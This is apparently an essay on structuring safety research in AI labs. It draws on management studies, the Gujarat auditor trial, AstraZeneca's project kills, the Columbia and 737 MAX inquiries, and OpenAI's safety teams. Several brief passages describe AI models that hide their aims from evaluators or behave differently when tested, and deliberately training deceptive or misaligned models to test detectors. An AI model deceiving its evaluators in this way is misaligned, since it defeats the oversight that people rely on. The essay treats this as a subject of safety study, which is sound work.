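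Ciba Vision, a maker of contact lenses, gave separate project teams wide freedom over methods, but its president, Glenn Bradley, chose the problems. In 1991 he picked six breakthrough projects and cancelled dozens of small research efforts on conventional lenses to pay for them. Each project got its own research, finance and marketing staff, and could set its own pay system and development process. All six leaders reported to one vice president, who settled conflicts with the old business. Annual sales rose from about $300 million to over $1 billion in ten years.

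Separating a new online unit from the newspaper failed at first at USA Today. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, gave Lorraine Cichowski free rein to build an online news service on a different floor, with outside recruits and its own culture. Cichowski sat on Curley's executive team, but the other executives saw her unit as a competitor and did not share their resources. The newspaper took most of the capital, and the online unit began to lose talented staff.

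Curley replaced Cichowski in 2000 and dismissed several senior executives who opposed sharing news across print, television and the web. The heads of the three units then met every day, and a common bonus tied to growth in all three media replaced their separate targets. The company made $60 million during the internet collapse, while other newspapers' profits plunged. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much the new structure contributed.

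A safety lab should be most wary of copying the common bonus. It worked at USA Today because senior managers were all supposed to pursue the same growth. In a lab, it would give the head of safety a personal stake in a launch that she might need to stop. A separate unit also gets money and chips through its senior-level link to the rest of the company, and that link can expose it to commercial pressure.

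### People who divide their own time

Gibson and Birkinshaw tested the other design with a survey of 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies. They asked whether each unit's management systems worked together toward its goals, which they call alignment (a different idea from AI alignment), and whether those systems helped it adapt. They sorted the units into four groups and compared the groups' performance on a seven-point scale.

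In the main analysis, senior and middle managers rated both their unit's ambidexterity and its performance. A second analysis used junior employees' ratings of ambidexterity and senior employees' ratings of performance.

| Type of unit | Units in main analysis | Performance, same raters | Performance, different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More coherent than adaptable | 7 | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| More adaptable than coherent | 11 | 3.74 | 3.88 |
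| Average on both | 18 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| High on both | 5 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

With different raters, the gap between the top and bottom groups shrank by about half, from 1.39 points to 0.72. The two ambidextrous groups had almost identical scores. Part of the original gap probably came from contented managers who gave their unit high marks for everything. But junior staff may know less about how well a unit adapts, and their errors would shrink the gap even if the original ratings were accurate.

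The performance score is close to a measure of managers' contentment. Managers rated how far they agreed that the organisation was achieving its full potential, that people at their level were satisfied with its performance, that it served customers well and that it let them do their best work. Gibson and Birkinshaw compared these answers with five years of financial results across ten companies and found a correlation of 0.75. This is reassuring but imprecise, because with so few companies the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

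They also theorize that people divide their time well when managers combine high demands (discipline and ambitious goals) with support and trust. In their view, too much demand burns people out, while too much support creates a "country club" where nobody gets anything done. The seven units that adapted poorly scored lower on both demands and support than all the others. The published version, *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2004), draws on 4,195 people in 41 units and concludes that these conditions improve performance by making a unit more ambidextrous.

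Interviews at the five most ambidextrous units give some evidence against simply leaving people alone. Three of the units belonged to a French automotive engineering company that had been a comfortable, informal place to work until about 1990, when executives imposed cost and quality targets and gave people personal objectives. The units had been drifting, but became more adaptable after the change. At a unit of an American oil and gas company, headquarters tightly controlled broad goals, large investments, risk assessment and pay, but left people considerable freedom in everything else.

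A safety lab could divide control in a similar way. Management would decide which dangers someone must investigate and how to assess them before a release, while researchers would choose their methods and spend part of their time on questions of their own. The interviews cannot establish that this works, since managers at successful units were explaining their own success, but they do suggest that direction and autonomy can be compatible.

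### What a small correlation means

Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*, attribute a corrected correlation of just 0.06 between ambidexterity and performance to a 2013 meta-analysis by Junni and colleagues, which averaged the results of many studies. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that go along with differences in the other. For 0.06 this is 0.0036, or about 0.4 percent. It is easier to picture with pairs of companies. If both measures follow bell curves with correlation *r*, the more ambidextrous of two randomly chosen companies performs better with probability

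½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

With *r* at 0.06, this happens about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. An executive who reorganised a company because of a relationship this weak would be unlikely to notice the benefit.

Kerry and DeSimone's own average correlation is higher, at 0.23, which corresponds to about 57 times in 100 and 5 percent of the differences in performance. Results varied widely across the 24 samples, and about 97 percent of that variation reflected something other than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular company.

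The results behind the 0.06 also vary a good deal. Junni and colleagues found positive and significant relationships under many conditions, particularly outside manufacturing. The relationships were stronger when studies used people's perceptions of performance and when they collected data at a single point in time. Both methods can make ambidexterity look more useful than it is.

Managers' perceptions can inflate the correlation between ambidexterity and performance because the same mood can influence every answer. Suppose that ambidexterity has no effect on performance, but that managers' general satisfaction with their companies accounts for 20 percent of the variation in their answers about ambidexterity and 20 percent in their answers about performance. The two sets of answers will have a correlation of 0.20, close to Kerry and DeSimone's average. Surveying more managers doesn't solve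 the problem if a good year has put all of them in a good mood.

Researchers can't tell from a one-time survey whether ambidexterity or high profits came first. A profitable company can afford to experiment while it keeps improving its main product, so profits may cause ambidexterity. Such surveys also miss companies that tried to do both and went bankrupt before the survey. Researchers can reduce these problems by following the same companies for years, but they still can't rule out that better managers produce both ambidexterity and profits.

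### When balance and separation help

Theory predicts that companies do best when they both explore and exploit, but the pooled evidence is mixed. *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance* (Mathias, 2014) combined 117 studies of more than 21,000 firms. Exploration and exploitation were each strongly related to performance, but ambidexterity, or doing both, was less strongly related to it than a focus on either. Kerry and DeSimone's averages follow the same order, with 0.28 for exploration, 0.26 for exploitation and 0.23 for the two combined, though these differences are small.

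Part of the difficulty is that researchers measure ambidexterity in incompatible ways. Some multiply a company's exploration score by its exploitation score, others add them, and others take the difference as a sign of imbalance. A company that scores 2 out of 7 on both and one that scores 6 on both are equally ambidextrous by the difference, but the second scores nine times as high by the product.

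Kerry and DeSimone propose measuring how much of the variation in performance exploration and exploitation explain jointly. This joint part made up about 38 percent of the variation that the two explained, and separate estimates of each would count it twice. They take the overlap as support for the theory that exploration and exploitation reinforce each other. The overlap could also arise if contented managers rated exploration, exploitation and performance all highly.

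*Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation* (Mathias, Mckenny and Crook, 2018) combined 52 studies covering more than 13,000 observations of organisations. Ambidexterity, meaning the pursuit of both exploration and exploitation, was more strongly related to performance in older firms and in firms that did both simultaneously throughout the organisation. The relationship was weaker in studies that tracked changes in ambidexterity over time and in those that measured long-term performance.

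The weaker long-term result is a problem for the theory, since the usual argument for exploration is that its benefits come later. Kerry and DeSimone found the opposite for their joint measure, which explained about 12 percent of performance over periods longer than a year and 2.5 percent over shorter ones, but that comparison used only 12 samples. In both analyses, established firms benefit more than young ones, so a new lab has less reason to expect a gain from copying an old company's balance of exploration and exploitation.

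*Ambidexterity and innovation* (Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger meta-analysis, also does not support the idea that balance itself helps. It combined 1,034 correlations from 330 studies and found that innovation explained how exploration and exploitation were related to performance, but not how ambidexterity, the combination of the two, was related to it. Any gain a company gets from combining them does not seem to come mainly through more innovation.

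*Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity* (Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019), the largest study comparing the two designs, analysed 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations. Structural separation helped firms of all sizes to balance exploration and exploitation, and it helped more in high-technology environments. Service firms did better without it. AI labs work with advanced technology, but many also sell a service that they update constantly, so these results give reasons both for and against separation in AI labs.

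That study measured balance rather than performance, and a company could balance its efforts perfectly and still lose money. The other meta-analyses have a gap that matters more to a safety lab, because they measure performance or innovation, and neither depends on whether research serves safety.

Drift toward capabilities work could therefore count as success, as in the studies of secure funding and free hours. A separate unit's structure could look like a failure if the unit found two serious faults and delayed two launches. A lab that chose its structure from these averages could end up with the one most effective at moving safety researchers into product development.

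### Too little slack and too much

Both designs need slack, and a lab has to decide how much to provide. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies and argued that slack and innovation have an inverted-U relationship. Departments with intermediate slack innovated most. Those with little slack lacked the resources for experiments that might fail, while those with a great deal experimented more but were less disciplined about which projects they continued.

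The simplest equation with this shape is

*I* = *a* + *bS* − *cS*²,

where *I* is innovation and *S* is slack. The number *b* captures the benefit of extra experiments and *c* the growing cost of lost discipline. Innovation is highest when

*S* = *b* / 2*c*.

If bad projects cost twice as much to detect and stop, *c* doubles and the best amount of slack halves. By this reasoning, a safety team that can reliably test its own ideas can make good use of more free time than one that can't.

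In a companion article, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), Nohria and Gulati recommend asking how much slack is best instead of whether slack is good. Their inverted U does not show what percentage of slack would be best for other organisations. A department with no spare hours could benefit from more slack, while one with a large idle budget could benefit from less.

Later studies partly support the curve. Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, found a similar pattern in financial data on publicly traded American firms from 1993 to 2011. They compared each firm with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms, such as industry. The pattern also held in economic downturns. But they measured spending on research and development, which can rise without leading to more discoveries.

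*A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship* compared combinations of different kinds of slack at 437 manufacturing firms. Firms with moderately high levels of slack innovated more, and those with low levels innovated least. This suggests that the best level may be well above the middle, and that too little slack is a greater concern than too much for a lab running at full capacity.

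Pierce and Aguinis (2013), in *The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management*, treat slack as one case of a general rule. They argue that everything in management that seems beneficial stops helping past some point, and often starts to do harm. Because that point depends on context, and the benefit may level off without falling, almost any result can fit the rule. The rule is a useful reason not to assume that 20 percent free time must be better than 15, but it can't be used to predict which is better in a given lab.

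The best amount of slack may also differ between people. *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on interviews with knowledge workers and a later test of a model on 427 employees of North American companies. How people responded to slack depended on their expertise and on how innovative they considered themselves. Different employees also benefited from different resources, whether time, technology or support. Self-ratings are an unreliable basis for allocating free time, since confident people are not always the most inventive, but the findings are still a reason not to give everyone the same allowance. For example, an experienced researcher might need compute more than time, while a newcomer might need a colleague's help.

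### Formal procedures and unauthorised projects

Procedures can eliminate slack even if nobody cuts hours, because they determine which work people can easily justify. Former 3M researchers blamed Six Sigma for this, but the company changed too much at once to test the claim. *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (Benner and Tushman, 2002) provides a better test. It compares 20 years of patents in the paint and photography industries with companies' certifications under ISO 9000, a set of standards for documenting and controlling procedures.

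Companies that adopted more of these procedures produced more patents based on knowledge they already used, and such patents became a larger share of their total. Benner and Tushman conclude that exploitation crowds out exploration, but that share can grow without any loss of novel work. If a company goes from 50 familiar and 50 novel patents to 80 familiar and 50 novel ones, the novel share falls from half to 38 percent. Companies also chose when to adopt the procedures, perhaps because they had already decided to concentrate on existing products.

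The finding is still a reason to use different procedures for different kinds of safety work. If a lab put early research through the same standardised process as its release tests, researchers might prefer making small improvements to existing tests, which are easy to document in advance, to searching for dangers that no current test can detect.

When official procedures are too restrictive, some researchers work in secret. Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014), in *Going Underground*, studied bootlegging, which means pursuing research projects without the organisation's formal support. People who did more of it tended to be more innovative. Hiding an idea gives its inventor time to develop it before anyone judges it. Richard Drew did this with masking tape. The most able people may be the most willing to break rules, so talent could explain some of the relationship.

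Bootlegging was associated with better results in units that were already innovative and where colleagues did it too. But when the organisation was making its research process more formal, people who increased their bootlegging became less likely to innovate. Secret projects were therefore a poor way to escape tighter control, even though researchers might have wanted them most at that time.

AI labs have further reasons not to rely on bootleg projects. A researcher can think about a problem in secret, but a large training run uses chips that the lab has to allocate. An unauthorised run could also evade the security rules for a dangerous model. A small, openly available compute quota would still let researchers develop an idea before defending it, which is the main advantage of bootlegging, and would leave a record of what they did.

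### Trading pay for freedom to publish

Scientists accept lower salaries in exchange for some freedoms. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern studied biologists with several job offers and compared the salaries with how far each employer let its scientists take part in open science, for instance by publishing. Aghion and colleagues use the 20 to 30 percent pay differences from this study in their argument for academic freedom.

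Stern compared the offers each scientist received and found that employers that allowed more open science paid less. Comparing offers to the same person was essential because the best scientists can get both high pay and permission to publish, so comparing different people may suggest that freedom doesn't reduce pay. The scientists were also making real career decisions, which makes this stronger evidence of what they value than a survey asking whether they like freedom.

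A lab that restricts publication therefore has to pay more or accept people who care less about publishing. The second option is more worrying for rigour, because such researchers are less likely to press for the release of an awkward finding, even if they are excellent at their work. However, the jobs in Stern's study offered freedom to publish science in general, and an employer can allow that while still blocking a paper that would embarrass it.

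Freedom to publish may also benefit the employer. *Measuring Competence?* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1994) used data on research programmes at ten large drug companies. Companies that promoted scientists partly for their publications and reputation outside the firm were more productive, as measured by important patents. Scientists who publish have to keep up with their field, and outside colleagues are more willing to share ideas with people who do the same. The study does not establish how much the promotion policy contributed, because well-run companies may have adopted it along with other good policies.

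A later study by Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, *Balancing Incentives* (1999), addresses the danger that scientists will neglect practical work in order to publish papers. The study found that drug companies with strong promotion incentives for basic research also gave stronger rewards for success in applied research. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that a strong reward for one task draws effort away from other tasks unless the employer rewards those too. A lab that pays its researchers for improving the product might therefore protect safety work by rewarding it just as strongly, if it can recognise good safety work.

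Outside scientists can help with that, because their opinion of a paper doesn't depend on the lab's launch schedule. But many of them admire methods that make models more capable, so a promotion committee that counted citations might undervalue a careful report that an existing safety test still works.

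## Evidence from other industries on protecting safety judgments from commercial pressure

Outside scientists can judge a safety finding only if the lab releases it. Pollution auditors, drug developers and aerospace engineers also produce findings that can cost their employer or client a lot of money. Researchers or official investigators in each field have studied what happens to such findings and what makes people more likely to report them.

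### Who pays the auditor: a randomised trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Strict formal rules let the regulator decertify an auditor for a false report and barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

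Working with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
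- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the check readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

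Late in the second year, the checkers also visited plants under the old system. At these plants, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely put a pollutant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, but 59 percent of the check readings were. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, so the plants looked compliant but not suspiciously clean.

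The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This estimate is less reliable than the one for false reports, because it depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for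 plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. An honest safety evaluation may similarly do little to change an AI lab's behaviour unless someone can impose consequences for a bad result.

Duflo and colleagues could not test the four parts separately, and they expected some to fail alone. Higher pay would not stop a plant from bribing an auditor if nobody checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would attract business despite the checks. There is some weaker evidence on individual parts. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, but not at plants under the new one, where checks had been routine for nearly two years.

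An AI lab could copy the random checks by having outsiders repeat a fifth of its safety tests. Their deterrent effect would depend on how many tests the lab runs. If each test independently has a 20 percent chance of a repeat, the probability that someone repeats at least one of *n* falsified tests is

1 − 0.8ⁿ.

This gives 89 percent for ten falsified tests but only 20 percent for one. A lab that runs a few decisive tests before a release would need all of them repeated.

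Checks of this kind also require a measurement that someone else can repeat. A second person can sample the same chimney, but evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims. The auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterwards. Ines suspects much the same of her lab's model, and replacing the evaluator would not solve that problem.

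Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say in who audits whom. The national Environment Audit Rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but leave the fees and payment method to later guidelines. Under the rules, an auditor's duties include audits assigned by a project's own developer, which could weaken the reform if developers can choose and pay for those audits. The trial is much stronger evidence for the full package than for random assignment alone.

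### Rewarding people who stop failing projects

Drug companies must repeatedly decide whether to continue with a candidate drug. Phase I trials mainly test its safety in a small number of people, Phase II trials check for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it in a large group. A team that recommends stopping may be ending its own work.

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared large, established companies with younger ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug. The younger companies were more likely to move a candidate from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their candidates went on to Phase III or won approval. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable product are reluctant to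 drop it, even when doing so would benefit shareholders.

Better scientists could explain the established companies' better results, but not why the younger companies let more candidates through the first stage. The pattern was also stronger among younger companies with large cash reserves. Spare money can therefore let a company continue a project long after the evidence shows that it is weak.

A safety researcher with a single research agenda is in a similar position to a company with one drug. If she has spent three years on a method for detecting deception, she may lose her reputation, her team and her reason for being at the lab by admitting that it doesn't work. Freedom to choose her topic may make this worse, because she will have chosen the method herself. A lab could make it easier for her to stop by promising her another project, much as a large drug company can move its staff to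 the next candidate drug.

A large company's performance targets can also create the problem. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) describes the company's review of its projects from 2005 to 2010, which found that it had judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing. Teams responded by advancing weak candidates and adding back-up molecules that were often only slight variations on the first. One project had seven back-ups, which all failed because of the same toxicity problem. In 40 percent of the projects that ended because the drug didn't work, the team said it had lacked either clear data linking the drug's target to the disease or a well-validated animal model.

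Mene Pangalos, who joined AstraZeneca in 2010 to run early research, describes more of these habits in the IDEA Collider interview *Mene Pangalos, AstraZeneca*. Scientists lowered doses until a candidate passed its safety tests, without checking whether the lower dose still affected the target. As candidates advanced, the scientists grew less confident in them, while the commercial staff grew more confident and forecast ever larger markets. By his account, AstraZeneca put the second-most candidates into trials of any company in the industry but launched the second-fewest drugs.

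AstraZeneca's "5R" framework required teams to show that they had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. "Right tissue" meant evidence that the drug reached its target in the body and acted on it. Mene Pangalos, the company's research head, also rewarded and celebrated "good kills", well-founded decisions to stop a project. Scientists earned credit when a candidate was approved for Phase III trials, but Pangalos left that decision to someone outside his organisation so that his teams could not game the measure.

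According to an Endpoints News article about Pangalos's departure from AstraZeneca, the company brought 4 percent of its candidates through Phase III before the reform, compared with an industry average of 6 percent. Between 2012 and 2016, its rate was 19 percent, while the industry's fell to 4 percent.

However, a success rate can rise without producing more drugs. Suppose a company starts 100 candidates and four succeed, a rate of 4 percent. If it had dropped 79 of the failures before they entered the count, four out of 21 would have succeeded, or 19 percent. AstraZeneca put forward far fewer candidates after the reform, so some of its gain may have come from dropping failures earlier. That still saves money and spares patients from pointless trials, but it is a smaller achievement than discovering nearly five times as many drugs.

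The comparison with the rest of the industry is also uncertain. *The endless frontier?*, an analysis of drug research productivity, found that failure rates had fallen at every stage of development across the industry, although the change in Phase III could have been due to chance. This seems inconsistent with an industry success rate that fell from 6 to 4 percent. The two sources may cover different companies or years, but the disagreement makes it hard to tell how much of AstraZeneca's improvement was specific to the company.

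Even if most of it was, the cause could be any of several changes. *Six decades of evidence*, a reply to a critic in a debate about why drugs fail, points out that AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets, selected patients, modelled doses and assessed safety. The company narrowed its research to a few diseases as well, and Pangalos says his organisation shrank from about 5,000 people to 2,500. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data covered well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, so they don't show how well the framework handles new biology. AstraZeneca's own employees and shareholders wrote the papers that report the success rates.

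Rewarding people for stopping projects can also lead them to stop good ones. AstraZeneca wrote off olaparib, a cancer drug, then revived it after company scientists found it could help ovarian cancer patients with a particular genetic mutation, according to pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*. Paying staff for every cancellation encourages them to cancel too many projects, just as paying them for every drug candidate encouraged them to advance too many.

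A "good kill" therefore needs evidence that the test was fair. When Pangalos arrived, he would ask whether a failed drug had reached its target, and often nobody knew. The team could not tell whether its theory of the disease was wrong or the drug had never reached the target. An AI safety team has the same difficulty if its method for detecting deception finds nothing. Before dropping the method, the team could train a model to deceive in a known way and check whether the method detects the deception. If it doesn't, the team has evidence that the method is at fault, and the lab has a better reason to reward the team for stopping.

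### What authority the safety engineers had

Drug companies have hundreds of failures to count, but major aerospace accidents are rare, so most of the evidence about them comes from official inquiries. Investigators can question the people involved and read their emails. But they already know which warnings were right, which makes those warnings look clearer than they did at the time. They also rarely examine similar organisations that had no accident.

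On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth sixteen days later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA had committed to launching a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Foam had struck the shuttle Atlantis in October 2002. Managers decided not to classify that strike as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would normally have required them to resolve the problem before the next flight. Shuttles kept flying while the investigation was open.

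During Columbia's flight, engineers asked three times for images of the wing, but managers never obtained them. The engineers had to show that they needed the images, which was difficult without first seeing the damage. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email strongly objecting to the decision but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff attended the meetings but were passive, and gave dissenting engineers no other channel for their concerns.

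When the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. After the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, a commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it still lacked that authority and an independent budget.

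The Board recommended a separate technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board took the US Navy's submarine programmes as one of its models.

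The Boeing 737 MAX case differs because the safety engineers had formal authority but worked for the company they were supposed to check. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the aircraft in September 2020.

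US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate parts of its work to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives" could approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid and managed them.

| | Main source of funding | Reporting line | Formal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle safety staff | The shuttle programme | Mostly managers at their space centre | Advise at reviews and sign off on flights |
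| Boeing's authorized representatives | Boeing | Boeing managers, under FAA oversight | Approve designs and tests for the FAA |
| The Columbia board's proposed authority | NASA headquarters | NASA headquarters | Grant or refuse waivers and verify readiness to launch |

The House committee described strong cost and schedule pressure as Boeing tried to catch up with a rival Airbus model. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new plane. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, a label that could have meant more certification work and training. An authorized representative agreed with the approach.

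A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that some authorized representatives knew about the test but found no evidence that they told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

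Neither inquiry can show that a different reporting line would have prevented the accident. A bad technical assumption also contributed to each accident, and managers might have ignored an independent office. The inquiries establish that people inside both organisations had information that should have raised doubts, and that passing it on was difficult or risky for them. Promising those engineers more free time would have done little to reduce that difficulty or risk.

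### The case against separate safety units

The usual objection to an independent safety unit is that it will know less than the engineers it oversees and have less influence over them. Engineers share half-formed worries with people they work with every day but may be more guarded with an office that can stop their project. Managers may also stop thinking about safety because a separate unit is responsible for it.

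Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. In *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1990) studied the bodies that oversaw shuttle safety before the Challenger accident. An outside advisory panel was relatively independent, but it depended on NASA for information and could examine only part of the programme. NASA's internal safety staff were closer to the work, but they depended on the agency for money and people. Neither group detected the danger in time.

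The FAA had the same difficulty with the 737 MAX. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from several countries' aviation regulators, found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. A regulator further from Boeing's engineers might have known even less. The FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers partly because the manufacturers' staff understand the aircraft best.

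Research on credit ratings is more favourable to separation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single rating agency, which had one team that rated complex debt products and another that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team judged more accurately than the more business-oriented rating team, and the size of the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. So a separate team inside a company can have enough information to judge well. But the monitoring team seems to have had too little influence, because the gap could not have predicted downgrades if the published ratings had fully reflected its judgments from the start.

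NASA's experience after Columbia shows what a stronger position can and cannot achieve. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety formally opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove he was right to take the risk. But unlike Rocha's email in 2003, the objection reached the person making the decision, and Griffin had to answer for overruling it.

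An organisation can also keep safety staff among the engineers but change who controls their careers. After the crashes, Boeing stopped having its authorized representatives report to the managers responsible for building aircraft. An expert panel required by Congress reported in 2024 that this reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but did not eliminate them, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. Managers who no longer supervise a safety engineer can therefore still influence her if they set her pay.

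In an AI lab, Ines could sit with the team that trains the model and read its daily results, while the head of safety decided her pay and promotion. The lab would also have to prevent the training team from influencing those decisions by complaining informally that she was difficult to work with. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who have nearly the same access as employees, are another attempt to combine independence with knowledge, but they may still depend on the lab to let them stay.

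Separating safety reviewers from the work they judge can make new hazards harder to spot, but it interferes less with tests for known ones. Gujarat's pollution auditors could measure everything they needed in a few hours at a plant because the law already listed the pollutants. An outsider can repeat an established test on an AI model just as easily. Nobody has such a list for new kinds of failure, and the first clue may be a strange result that a training engineer mentions over lunch. A lab could therefore put independent people in charge of its standard release tests, but it would need someone closer to the work to look for new dangers.

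### Choosing a question and reporting the answer

The Gujarat auditors became more honest without gaining any freedom to choose their topic. Under the new system they could not choose which plants to visit, and they had to measure the same pollutants by the same methods as before. Clients could no longer influence their pay, and checks on their work made lying risky. The trial is therefore strong evidence for protecting people who report unwelcome results, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they should choose their own questions.

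AstraZeneca's reform gave teams stricter criteria for their projects and rewarded them for admitting that a drug had failed. Scientists had less freedom to follow weak leads, but negative results became safer to report, so a directed agenda can coexist with protection for people who report them.

Columbia's engineers needed something between the two. They could not get the images they needed to assess the foam strike. Choosing the problem was not the main obstacle, because managers already knew that the team was studying it. A researcher is in a similar position if her lab assigns her a safety question but refuses her the compute to investigate it.

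Some of the evidence supports letting people pursue their own questions. AstraZeneca's scientists revived olaparib after the company had given up on it. At Boeing, an engineer serving as an authorized representative asked in 2015, three years before the first crash, whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The engineer was free to ask but had no power to make Boeing act on the answer, and the company kept the single-sensor design.

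A lab could let each evaluator spend a fixed part of the test budget, without asking the product team, on investigating any doubt that came up during the required release tests. The evaluator would report the result to someone with the authority to delay the release, and that person would have to give written reasons for releasing against the evaluator's advice.

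## Case record: OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's management has mostly directed its safety work by creating a team for a chosen problem and naming its leader. It has often reorganised these teams, while ChatGPT turned the company into a large business. Most of the public record concerns five teams.

| Team | Job | Leaders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Set up July 2023, disbanded May 2024 |
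| AGI Readiness | Advise on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI | Miles Brundage | Ended October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Help staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission | Joshua Achiam | Set up September 2024, ended February 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Make current models behave well and test them for dangers | Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | Placed under a joint head of research and safety, July 2026 |
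| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them | Subject leads who report to Jain | Disbanded July 2026 according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies |

Only Superalignment came with a public promise of compute.

### What the 20 percent pledge covered

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the new team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then use large amounts of compute to have it do much of the remaining work. It would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

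Superalignment was a directed agenda with a deadline, but its direction came from researchers who would have to carry it out, not from a product manager. Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement themselves.

OpenAI promised that a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 would go to the problem during those four years. The promise did not cover any compute the company secured later. Nor did it reserve the promised fifth for the team, and OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute to the work.

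OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement how it would spread the compute over the four years. One person familiar with the team said nobody ever explained this (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The pledge could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

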